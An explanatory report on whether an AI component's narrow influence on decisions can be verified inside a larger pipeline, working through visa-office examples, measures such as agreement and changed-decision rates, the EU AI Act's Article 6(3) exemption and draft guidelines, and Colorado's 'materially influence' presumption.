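# Can an AI component's narrowness be verified when it sits inside a larger pipeline?

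## What it means for an AI component to be narrow

An AI component is a system or module whose output feeds a later step in a larger process. Public agencies, employers and hospitals use such components to sort documents, extract data from forms, summarise files and pick out unusual cases before a person or another program makes the decision. Several laws exempt such components from their stricter rules, on the assumption that a tool with a small task does not shape the later steps. Whether anyone can check that assumption depends on which of two easily confused meanings "narrow" has.

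A visa office, for example, might receive 1,000 applications. One piece of software reads each application, sorts its documents into folders and sends it to one of several queues. A second tool compares each application with past fraud cases and flags some applications. An officer then reads each application and grants or refuses the visa. The chain of software and people is a pipeline, and the officer's grant or refusal is the downstream decision.

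Canada runs a similar system. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists triage tools that assign applications to officers "based on file properties" and an analytics tool for fraud trends. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department in charge, says in an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) that the fraud tool automatically identifies and assesses fraud risks in temporary resident applications. The department wrote in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that its sorting system for visitor visas "never refuses or recommends refusing applications".

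### Function and influence

A component has a narrow function when it performs a small, well-specified task, such as turning a scan into text. It has a narrow influence when downstream decisions would be nearly the same without its output. Anyone with the specification can identify the function, but someone has to measure the influence, because it depends on what officers do with the output, how much time they have and what else they look at. Someone also has to set the threshold for "nearly the same", since one office might tolerate five changed decisions in 1,000 and another none. Laws word this threshold in various ways, and the general term for influence above it is "material influence".

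The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a good example of a narrow function, a visa tool that scans each file, converts it to text, marks exact duplicates and sorts documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", "supporting evidence" and "translations". A reader can check each task against a description of the software. But a tool that does only these tasks can still change a visa decision. If it puts an employer's letter under "translations", the officer may look in "supporting evidence", find no proof of a job to return to, and refuse the visa.

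A component can also have a broad function but little influence. For example, a language model might write a full assessment of every application, with a recommended outcome, for officers who decide first and rarely open it. The model's function is about as broad as a component's can be, but its influence on the decisions may be close to zero.

A component's function is still some evidence of its influence. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) uses a scheme from automation research that divides tasks into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. It interprets the evidence as showing that automating decisions brings more problems and fewer benefits than automating the other three. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) uses a similar division, classing dashboards as presenting information and expert systems that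 recommend a course of action as automating decisions. A legislator could reasonably base a presumption about influence on this finding. But the finding is about kinds of task, so it doesn't establish whether the filing tool in a particular visa office has little effect on who gets a visa.

### Four measures that come apart

People tend to cite one of four numbers when arguing that a tool is or isn't harmless. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the component's output. The override rate is the share in which a person departs from that output. The average effect is the difference in the rate of an outcome, here refusal, with and without the component's output. The changed-decision rate is the share of cases that are decided differently because of the component.

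Suppose that without the flagging tool, officers would refuse 200 of the same 1,000 applications and grant 800. Suppose also that a flag points to refusal and no flag points to a grant. If the tool flags exactly those 200 files, agreement is 100% but influence is zero, because the same 200 people would be refused with the tool switched off.

The tool could instead flag a different 200 files, made up of 140 that officers would have refused and 60 that they would have granted. It would leave unflagged 60 files that officers would have refused. If the officers follow the tool every time, 60 grants become refusals and 60 refusals become grants. The office still refuses 200 people, so the average effect is zero, although 120 decisions changed. Agreement is again 100%. An auditor with only the agreement rate, the override rate and the average effect could not tell this office from the one where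 the tool did nothing.

Frequent overrides are also weak evidence of whether the tool influences officers' decisions. Suppose officers would refuse 200 people without the tool. If the tool flags 440 files, including those of all 200, and officers ignore the flags, they override it in 240 cases. If it instead flags 500 files, including the same 200, and the flags lead officers to refuse 60 more people, they still override it in 240 cases.

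| What the tool flags and what officers do | Agreement rate | Override rate | Average effect on refusals | Changed-decision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 files, exactly those officers would refuse anyway | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 200 files, 60 of which officers would have granted; officers follow the tool | 100% | 0% | 0 | 12% |
| 440 files; officers ignore the flags | 76% | 24% | 0 | 0% |
| 500 files; officers refuse 60 extra people because of the flags | 76% | 24% | +6 points | 6% |

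An override rate doesn't show that people are exercising good judgement. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

The gap between agreement and influence also appears in real decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk tool's bail recommendation in only some cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and 69.9% when the judge had not, a difference of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement would therefore have been there without the tool. By the trial's counts, the share of people who got cash bail was almost the same in both groups, at 25.2% without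 the recommendation and 25.6% with it. Higher agreement with almost no change in the bail rate suggests that the tool pushed some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it.

Laboratory researchers get closer to measuring influence by looking only at disagreements. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. They argue that reliance is undefined when the two already match. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a related measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the machine's answer. Both measures need a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. The visa officer leaves no such record, because the flag is on the screen when the file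 opens. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, notes that designs that show the advice from the start have no switching to count. For studies of this kind, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a comparison group instead, inferring how far people accepted the advice by comparing their decisions with those of people who never saw it.

Even a comparison group may not reveal how many decisions a tool changed. Say the visa office hides the flags on a random half of its files, and officers refuse 20% in both halves. The average effect is zero. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that such data can only bound the share of people whom a change leaves worse off, because nobody observes the decision each file would have received in the other half. The share of applicants who lose a grant because of the tool cannot exceed the 80% who would get a grant without it or the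 20% who are refused with it, so it is at most 20%. Out of 1,000 applicants, between 0 and 200 may have lost a visa because of the tool, with an equal number gaining one, so the tool may have changed anywhere from 0 to 40% of decisions.

That range is very wide, but knowing more about the files narrows it. If officers refuse nobody from some group of applicants in either half, the tool changed no decision in that group. A log of outputs and decisions cannot establish that the tool's influence is narrow, and an unchanged refusal rate in a good experiment does not quite establish it either. The formal treatment belongs with causal methods.

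### How a component acts on a decision

The most visible way a tool influences a decision is by recommending an outcome, or a score that amounts to one, which the officer then adopts. Two habits make this more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow machine output, or to miss what the machine fails to flag, despite other available evidence. Anchoring is the pull of a first number or judgement on a later one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that people may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Requiring a human to sign off does not remove these influences. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) sets out a formal scheme for recording such sign-offs, but treats the actual effect of AI assistance on the decision as an empirical question outside what the scheme can guarantee.

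A component can also act without proposing anything. Even ordering applications, which looks like the mildest case, can affect the outcome. If the sorting software puts a student's application at the back of the queue, the officer may not reach it until after the course has begun, when a grant is worth about as much as a refusal. If places are limited, there may be none left for the last applicants.

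Filtering goes further and takes files, or documents within a file, out of the officer's view. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) works through a hiring process in which an AI ranking with a cut-off determines which candidates reach the selection meeting. The people at the meeting exercise real judgement, but only over the candidates who remain, and the process drops the others "unseen by any human". Filtering also distorts the measures above, because agreement and override rates calculated from the meeting's decisions leave out everyone the filter removed, the people it affected most.

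Framing is how a case is presented to the decision-maker, including which facts are on the first screen, what a summary leaves out and what a folder is called. Even simple software can frame a case. Canadian visa officers use Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays application data and that, according to the department, contains no AI. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) conclude from the case law that a refusal may be unreasonable if such a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

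A flag can also change the outcome by changing how much attention a file gets. Suppose a flagged file gets forty minutes with a fraud specialist and an unflagged one gets five with a generalist. Two identical applications, one flagged by chance, may end differently because a longer search turns up more reasons to refuse. This can happen even if the specialist doesn't defer to the flag or know why the file arrived. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the general point that a system can redistribute attention, confidence and responsibility while a human keeps the final decision.

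Ordering, filtering, framing and the allocation of attention all happen before the officer starts to decide, so an inquiry that begins with the officer can miss them. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a paper on European data protection law, Binns and Veale (2021) argued that upstream automation can foreclose downstream outcomes despite human input, and that focusing on the last step distracts from the earlier ones. Reviewing their article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt described the "choice architecture" that earlier automated steps create for whoever decides last.

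### Who could check, and what they can see

The provider, which develops a component and places it on the market, knows the component's function best because it has the specification, the test results and usually the code. European law relies on that knowledge. According to the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose comes from the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and the provider itself assesses whether an exemption applies. It must document that assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and therefore before the system has contributed to any real decision. The provider could run a trial with volunteer officers by then, but it could not yet know how the officers in a given visa office will behave on a busy day.

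Providers also see little of the rest of the pipeline. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) models the pipeline as a graph and observes that those responsible for one component typically know which other components feed it directly, but seldom know the whole graph. This matters because components can influence a decision in combination. For example, either a "complex case" label from the sorter or a flag from the fraud tool might be enough to cause a refusal. If a file has both, removing one changes nothing, so each provider can truthfully report that its own tool made no difference. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes such effects as emergent, arising just from combining functions.

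The deployer, the party that uses the system, is better placed to measure influence because it holds the final decisions and can withhold the output from a random sample of files. IRCC takes a step in this direction by sending a percentage of the applications that its system has picked for a positive eligibility finding to full human review. This can catch approvals an officer would not have given, but it does not test what happens to the applications the system leaves for officers, which is where refusals come from. Deployers also do not know about every risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that knowledge of risks stays with suppliers, probably because of commercial confidentiality, and that some risks appear only once the system is in use.

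A regulator can demand documents from both the provider and the deployer, and in principle can evaluate the system itself. The documents are only as informative as what the two parties recorded. The European Commission wants the provider's file to describe the system's purpose, which condition for exemption applies, and why. It doesn't list data on downstream decisions, so a regulator that wants to assess the system's influence on those decisions would have to get the data from the deployer or order a trial.

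Courts review one case at a time, on its record. In *Haghshenas v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Canada's Federal Court accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled input for a work permit refusal, and held that the validity of the refusal depended on its reasonableness, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". Karas and Asadi read the later judgments as requiring an applicant who objects to the software to show how it affected the decision in that case. This is hard to show. The applicants in *Mehrara v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024) complained that they could learn little about Chinook's role, and the court cautioned that systematically deleting what such tools generate may not be best practice. Even a complete record would not show what the officer would have decided without the tool.

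## The European exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places strict duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. One route into that class is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, public benefits and migration. Helping an authority to examine visa applications is one of the listed uses. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system back out of the high-risk class. The European Commission calls this rule the filter mechanism. It applies if the provider intends the system to do any one of four things:

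- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a proper human review takes place
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed uses

All four conditions describe a system's function, but the exemption is based on the system's influence on decisions. Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, explains that a system does not materially influence a decision if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making", whether a human or a machine decides. The Act therefore treats a narrow function as evidence of narrow influence. The recital does not specify what share of decisions may change before the influence becomes material.

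The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, give the most detailed reading of these conditions. *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, are still likely to follow the guidelines.

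The European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says that a provider cannot escape the high-risk class by adding a requirement for human involvement. The human's role matters only as support for an argument that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system merely improves work a person has already completed.

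### The four conditions in the draft guidelines

A narrow procedural task changes the category, format or structure of data. The recital's examples are turning unstructured data into structured data, classifying incoming documents and detecting duplicates. The European Commission adds the example of a tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. In another of its examples, a tool that scans the documents in a visa file and sorts them into fixed folders can also qualify, but only if it does not hide documents, rank them evaluatively, suggest next steps, assess credibility or label anything "useful" or "less useful". The Commission regards such labels as value judgements likely to have a broader impact on the assessment.

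A visa-file sorter can be exempt if it files a bank statement under "supporting evidence", but not if it marks the statement "less useful". Anyone with the specification can check which it does. The distinction is also a sensible guess about which outputs influence decisions, since an officer who sees "less useful" has a reason to skip the page. But an officer can also miss a misfiled letter, and only measuring the sorter in use would show how often that changes a decision.

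The Commission's next example, a tool that flags incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant, could also count as performing a narrow procedural task, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea of low impact. If the tool wrongly flags a complete form, the applicant may lose weeks or miss a deadline. It is unclear whether the recital's definition covers this harm, because the definition concerns the substance of decisions and nobody has decided the merits of the application.

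The second condition, improving a completed human activity, requires a person to have finished the work and reached a result before the system refines it. According to the European Commission, the legislators deliberately chose "improve" over "review". The system must not be intended to produce a materially different result, and its improvements should not change anyone's rights, legal position or economic position. Tools that convert finished text into an accessible format or link each conclusion to its evidence meet the condition, but a tool that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one does not.

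The Commission also treats a tool that flags errors or contradictions in finished work as meeting the condition. Suppose a benefits officer drafts a refusal and the tool flags that the stated income doesn't match the payslip. The officer corrects the figure and grants the benefit. The tool did only what its specification describes, and it may well have prevented an injustice, but it also changed the claimant's economic position. If that change is attributed to the tool, the example contradicts the rule. If it is attributed to the officer, meeting the rule reveals little about the tool's influence, because officers could act on every flag.

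Under the third condition, on patterns in decisions, the European Commission openly accepts that a system may have some influence. Recital 53 gives the example of a system that detects inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. Such a system may compare a completed assessment with earlier ones, and the comparison may inform a human review that changes or replaces the assessment. The Commission sets three limits. First, the human assessment must be complete. Second, the system may only compare after the fact, and may not derive criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. Third, the human review must be meaningful and comprehensive, which means the reviewer needs information about the discrepancy as well as the flag, and must look again at what the first assessor considered.

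This condition therefore depends on how people behave after the provider has delivered the system. The provider can design a screen that explains each discrepancy but cannot make a supervisor with 200 flagged files read them properly. If supervisors change every flagged grade to match the pattern, the tool has in effect set those grades.

Under the fourth condition, a preparatory task comes before the actual assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. Recital 53 gives indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples, and requires that the output's possible impact on the later assessment be very low. The European Commission treats the task's role in the process and its closeness to the final human decision as decisive. Giving a decision-maker general information can be preparatory, but giving a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot.

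The Commission's example is a tool that gives a benefits officer references to the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and perhaps internal guidelines. The Commission considers this tool could be exempt because it neither analyses nor evaluates the case. That reasoning fits a tool that shows everyone the same list, but it is more doubtful for one that chooses provisions to suit the case. If such a tool omits an exception for carers that the officer doesn't know about, a carer may lose a benefit even though the tool never recommended anything.

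A step's proximity to the final decision is also a poor guide to its influence, because an early step can limit every later one. The Commission partly deals with this by refusing the exemption to a visa sorter that filters out or hides documents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), another law firm's commentary, highlights an example from the start of a pipeline, a system that writes job descriptions from inputs a recruiter has set. The Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task that does not meaningfully influence recruitment. However, the wording of an advertisement can affect who applies, and the employer has no record of people who never apply.

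### The bar on profiling

A system whose use is on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement about them. The European Commission also does not count as profiling the use of a customs tool that assesses the risk of goods from container numbers and routes, since the tool evaluates consignments and not people.

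A system that profiles people loses the exemption even if the decision is about someone else. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for deviations from an employer's past recruitment decisions, which could satisfy the third condition. But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it loses the exemption.

In a visa office, the bar would probably apply to a tool that scores each applicant's risk of fraud, because the score is a judgement of the applicant's reliability. It would apply even if officers ignored every score. Like the four conditions, then, the bar concerns what a system does, so a regulator can apply it without data on any decision.

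### Must an exempt system also lack influence?

If the four conditions describe a system's function but the exemption's purpose concerns its influence, a system could meet a condition and still change many decisions. Paragraph 88 of the European Commission's draft gives mixed guidance on this. It describes the conditions as exhaustive and alternative, so meeting one is enough even though certain risks might remain, and there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a risk. But it also requires the conditions to be interpreted in light of Article 6(3)'s opening rule that the system should not materially influence the outcome.

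Suppose a provider sells a visa sorter that does exactly what the Commission's example describes, and a visa office runs a careful trial and finds that misfiled letters lead to 15 extra refusals per 1,000 applications. The sorter still performs a narrow procedural task, so it stays exempt if the conditions are simply categories of task, but it never qualified if each condition also requires a lack of influence.

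Several passages support treating the conditions as categories. The Commission rules out a separate assessment and writes that a system meeting a condition "typically" does not materially influence decisions, which allows for exceptions. The third condition is also meant to let a comparison inform a second look, so it would have little use if any influence at all disqualified a system.

Other passages treat influence as part of the test. The Commission bases its assessment of the legal-reference tool on both the kind of task the tool performs and its lack of material influence on the decision. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, also ties the exemption to the absence of any significant risk of harm.

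A middle reading fits most of this text. Influence helps determine which kinds of task count as narrow or preparatory, which is why a "useful" label falls outside the exemption, but the provider doesn't have to prove separately that its tool lacks influence. On this reading, a trial in one visa office would not by itself end the sorter's exemption, but the exemption could also cover a tool known to change decisions. The Court of Justice could reject that result, since the opening rule of Article 6(3) is law and paragraph 88 is only draft guidance. A provider that had never measured its tool's influence would then have little to defend itself with. This uncertainty arises because the European test starts with the task, whereas Colorado's competing test starts with a presumption that an output influenced the decision.

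### Systems built from several components

A provider could try to use the exemption by splitting one high-risk system into small modules. For example, a hiring product might have one module that extracts job titles from CVs, a second that puts the titles into a standard form, a third that adds up the years in each job, and a fourth that sorts candidates by the total. The product as a whole ranks candidates, even though each of the first three modules looks procedural on its own.

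In paragraph 75, the European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system when they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption if the overall configuration influences key aspects of the decision. The rule also covers agentic systems, in which AI agents plan and carry out linked steps, if those steps together serve a high-risk purpose.

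Paragraph 90 repeats the rule in broader words. It denies the exemption to a component of a complex system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision, "or where the AI system is part of complex interconnected systems", such as agentic ones. Read literally, the second half would make a duplicate checker high-risk merely because an agent can call it in one of the listed uses. That would be strange, and paragraph 75 doesn't support it. Freshfields includes only the first half in its summary of the limit. The Commission could settle this by repeating the requirement of a shared high-risk purpose in the final text.

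Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep the exemption if it is "genuinely separable" from that system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. Functions that are separable, enter service independently and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose are outside the high-risk class altogether.

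Under these paragraphs, a regulator assessing a group of tools has to find out whether their joint outputs materially influence a decision. A specification is at least a starting point for assessing a single tool, but no module's specification contains information about the group's combined influence.

In the visa office, the sorter and the fraud scorer are clearly not "separable" if the scorer reads only the documents the sorter puts in the "supporting evidence" folder. If the scorer reads the original files instead, the software is separate, but the same officer still looks at both the folders and the score. The Commission does not explain whether "joint outputs" include outputs that only the officer combines. If they do, hardly any two tools used on the same case are separable. Otherwise, a provider could keep the software separate and leave the officer to combine the outputs.

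### What evidence would show separability

The Commission does not list what evidence a provider should produce on this point. The easiest evidence to gather is a map of which modules read which outputs, backed by access logs. The map has to include folder names, document order and confidence scores, because a later module can depend on any of these. A complete map can show that no software link exists. Separate contracts and installation are weaker evidence because they show that a component can run alone but give little information about its effect once someone connects it.

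A provider could also run a removal test, putting the same 1,000 files through the fraud scorer twice, once with the sorter's folders and once with all the documents in a single pile. If 40 files cross the threshold for a fraud flag in one run but not the other, the sorter affects the flags. If none do, and the files are a random sample of those the office receives, the provider can be 95% confident that the sorter changes the flag on fewer than about 3 files in 1,000. The provider can do this before it sells anything, because no officer needs to take part. But the test covers only the link between the two programs, and finding out whether the folders affect officers requires data on officers' decisions.

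Agentic systems make both kinds of evidence harder to produce. An agent may choose each step based on the result of the last, so the map can differ from case to case. Its results may also vary between identical runs, so the provider would need to know how often the flags change when it removes nothing, and then whether they change more often without the component. Other agents may also take over the removed agent's work. Dividing responsibility among agents requires the causal methods for attributing an outcome to one component.

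The party that needs this evidence may be unable to get it. An agency might buy a sorter from one company and a scorer from another and connect them. Freshfields notes that a deployer or other third party can take on a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Under Article 25 of the Act, as amended in 2026, the original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and the seller of an exempt sorter has good reason to specify that.

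A second rule in the same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on information and technical access. The rule would help an agency only once everyone accepts that the sorter is part of a high-risk system, which is the point in dispute.

### How authorities check the provider's claim

Under Article 6(4) the provider must document, before marketing, its own assessment that a system is exempt, and it must register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wants the document to contain four things:

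- a description of the system's intended purpose
- the reason the system's use is on the high-risk list
- the condition or conditions for exemption that apply, and why
- the reason the system does not perform profiling

A provider can supply all four items without having observed a single decision. Evidence of influence would belong in the third item, but the provider can complete it with an argument from the specification. For the visa sorter, the provider could write that the software files documents into fixed folders and evaluates nothing. That would be true, but it would not show whether misfiled documents cause refusals.

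Measurement is still possible despite the timing of the document. Article 60 of the Act, in the version the European Union adopted in 2026, allows providers to test high-risk systems from the Annex III list in real conditions before marketing them, alone or with deployers. A provider unsure whether its sorter is exempt could treat it as high-risk for a trial, withhold the folders from a random half of the files and compare the decisions, though nothing in the Commission's list requires this.

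Once a provider claims the exemption, the duties in Chapter III of the Act no longer apply to the provider or the deployer. Some of those duties would have produced information about how people use the system. For example, certain deployers of Annex III systems must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using a system, and update the assessment when relevant elements change. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. A deployer that accepts a provider's claim of exemption doesn't have to carry out the assessment.

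Under Article 80, market surveillance authorities may evaluate a system that a provider has classed as exempt, ask the provider to bring it into line with the high-risk rules and request corrective action. They can also impose penalties, which the European Commission says are for providers found to have misclassified a system to circumvent those rules. A provider that honestly misjudged its tool's influence would therefore probably face only an order to correct the classification.

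For some systems, the 2026 amendments divide this task between two authorities. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has exclusive power over most systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system. It can order such a company to give access to the system and to preserve data. But national authorities still supervise most deployers of these systems. If a model developer sells an agent that sorts job applications, the AI Office can examine the agent, but the employer, supervised by a national authority, holds the records of who got an interview. The two authorities must cooperate, but measuring the agent's influence would require data from both the developer and the employer.

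### Registration after the 2026 amendments

Exempt systems still have to be registered. In Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it also deleted two items from Annex VIII, which sets out what the registration entry contains. These were a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers its system not to be high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available.

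An applicant who looks up a visa sorter can therefore expect to find its stated purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but not the provider's reasons or the countries that use it. The provider keeps its reasons in a file that authorities can request. The European Commission also encourages deployers to check the database before they buy a system. They will see that a provider has claimed an exemption but find little to help them judge whether the claim is sound.

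The legislators justified the shorter entry on grounds of proportionality and cost. In consultations, stakeholders had called for measures to make the Act easier to implement, and the preamble describes a heavier compliance burden than expected. Civil society groups have pushed the other way, though their clearest recent statement concerns a different part of the Act, the rules for the most advanced AI models. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders about those rules from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

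That objection applies at least as well to Article 6(3), where the provider's declaration removes most of the obligations. One could reply that the provider must still keep a file and register the system, and that it risks a penalty. These safeguards should deter a provider from lying about what its system does, but they help much less when a provider describes its system accurately and doesn't know how much officers rely on it.

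### Dates and the status of the guidelines

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with Article 6(3) and the duty to document an exemption. The postponement did not cover the registration duty, but that duty depends on a conclusion under Article 6(3), so in practice it has little effect before December 2027. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards missed two deadlines and that only one had been published.

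The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Whether a visa sorter already in use is exempt may therefore have no practical consequence until 2030. For a CV sorter that a private employer bought before the 2027 deadline, the exemption may never matter.

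The guidelines are also late. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission should have issued them by 2 February 2026. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* says that the detailed guidance that industry had been asking for arrived in the same week as the postponement. The consultation was to close on 23 June, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, says it was extended to 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

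In late November the guidelines still appeared to be a draft. Freshfields expected the Commission to consult the AI Board, which brings together the member states, and to hold another round of public comment before adopting them. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), a summary of the board's 18 November meeting, does not mention the guidelines. The board does not expect to meet again until early March 2027.

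## Colorado's presumption that an output influenced the decision

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, covers automated decision-making technology only when someone uses it to "materially influence" a decision about a person's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The state's attorney general has proposed presuming such influence when the decision-maker saw a tool's output and the decision was consistent with it.

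The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 act that never took effect. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a working group convened by the governor negotiated the replacement while a federal lawsuit challenged the 2024 act on constitutional grounds. The lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement, but only because a new law was likely.

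The 2024 act covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that a system met this test if it assisted a decision and could alter it. The new act requires an actual effect, which is harder to establish. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) notes that the new act also drops the mandatory impact assessments, where a deployer might have recorded evidence of such an effect. A deployer's main duties now are to give notice that it uses a covered tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, to describe the tool's role. It must also let the person correct the data and, where commercially reasonable, get a human review.

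### The definition and its exclusions

An output materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one that is not too small to matter. The Colorado General Assembly lists constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying as ways to affect an outcome, along with "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

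The second part is unclear when a tool changes how someone decides without changing the decision. For example, a manager might use a tool that ranks job applicants, then hire the person she would have picked anyway. "Affects the outcome" suggests that the decision would have been different without the output, but the Act doesn't settle whether a case like this counts as material influence.

Some of Colorado's exclusions depend on a tool's function or field of use and apply however much the tool influences decisions. The rest stop applying once the tool's influence is material.

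| What the Act excludes | Does material influence end the exclusion? |
|---|---|
| Calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets without machine learning | No |
| A tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review | No |
| Advertising, search, cybersecurity, fraud prevention and sanctions compliance | No |
| Routine scheduling, administrative routing, customer service triage and similar low-stakes processes | Yes |
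| Using a tool to summarise, organise or present information for human review | Yes, if the influence comes from a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference |
| Narrow procedural tasks and data processing | Yes, and so does any prediction or inference about a consumer |

As the last row shows, Colorado does not exclude a narrow procedural task that materially influences decisions, even if the software works exactly as specified. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave this question open.

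However, summarising and routing appear in both halves of the table. Suppose a landlord's software only sends rental applications to different queues, and the applications in the slow queue arrive after the flats have gone. The exclusion for administrative routing would not protect the landlord if this materially influenced who got a flat. The broader exclusion for tools that solely route information would protect the landlord, because such a tool is not automated decision-making technology. The attorney general adopts this reading in the draft standards and concludes that the tool's output falls outside the term "materially influence".

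Much therefore depends on the word "solely". A summary that describes an applicant's work history as "unstable" probably does more than summarise, since the draft standards count any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion as an inference. If a summary instead leaves out the applicant's best reference, it contains no inference and could remain excluded, even if the applicant loses the flat as a result. The exclusion also covers only tools that present information "for human review of administrative processing", where "of" may be a slip for "or". Read literally, the phrase would exclude far fewer tools.

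Colorado calls the provider a developer, a term that includes anyone who makes a component designed or marketed for use in a covered tool. A component maker who doesn't know that someone has built the component into such a tool is not a developer. Because coverage depends on use, the same CV parser might be part of a covered tool at one employer and not at another. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would require a company that builds a covered component into its own covered product to pass on the component's documentation. That documentation covers intended uses, training data and known limitations, but need not include any figure for how often the output changes a decision.

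### Two draft standards

The attorney general's office also published two possible readings of "materially influence" in August and invited comments on which to adopt. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) includes the same presumption in both. It applies to an output that limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, recommendation or other inference, if three things are true:

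- the output concerns the person the decision is about
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it screened the data the decision-maker saw
- it is consistent with the outcome

The deployer can then rebut the presumption with evidence. The two standards differ in what makes a factor de minimis and in which evidence counts.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor is de minimis if | its impact on the outcome is only "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | it is not a substantial factor |
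| Effect of larger factors | They do not in themselves make the output de minimis | They may do so, if they are independent of the output and played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that rebuts the presumption | The decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, did not view it, decided inconsistently with it, or applied another documented and consistent rule, such as a minimum grade average. Other persuasive evidence of independent judgement also counts | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with that information, and the decision-maker had both the authority and the subject knowledge to decide on that basis |

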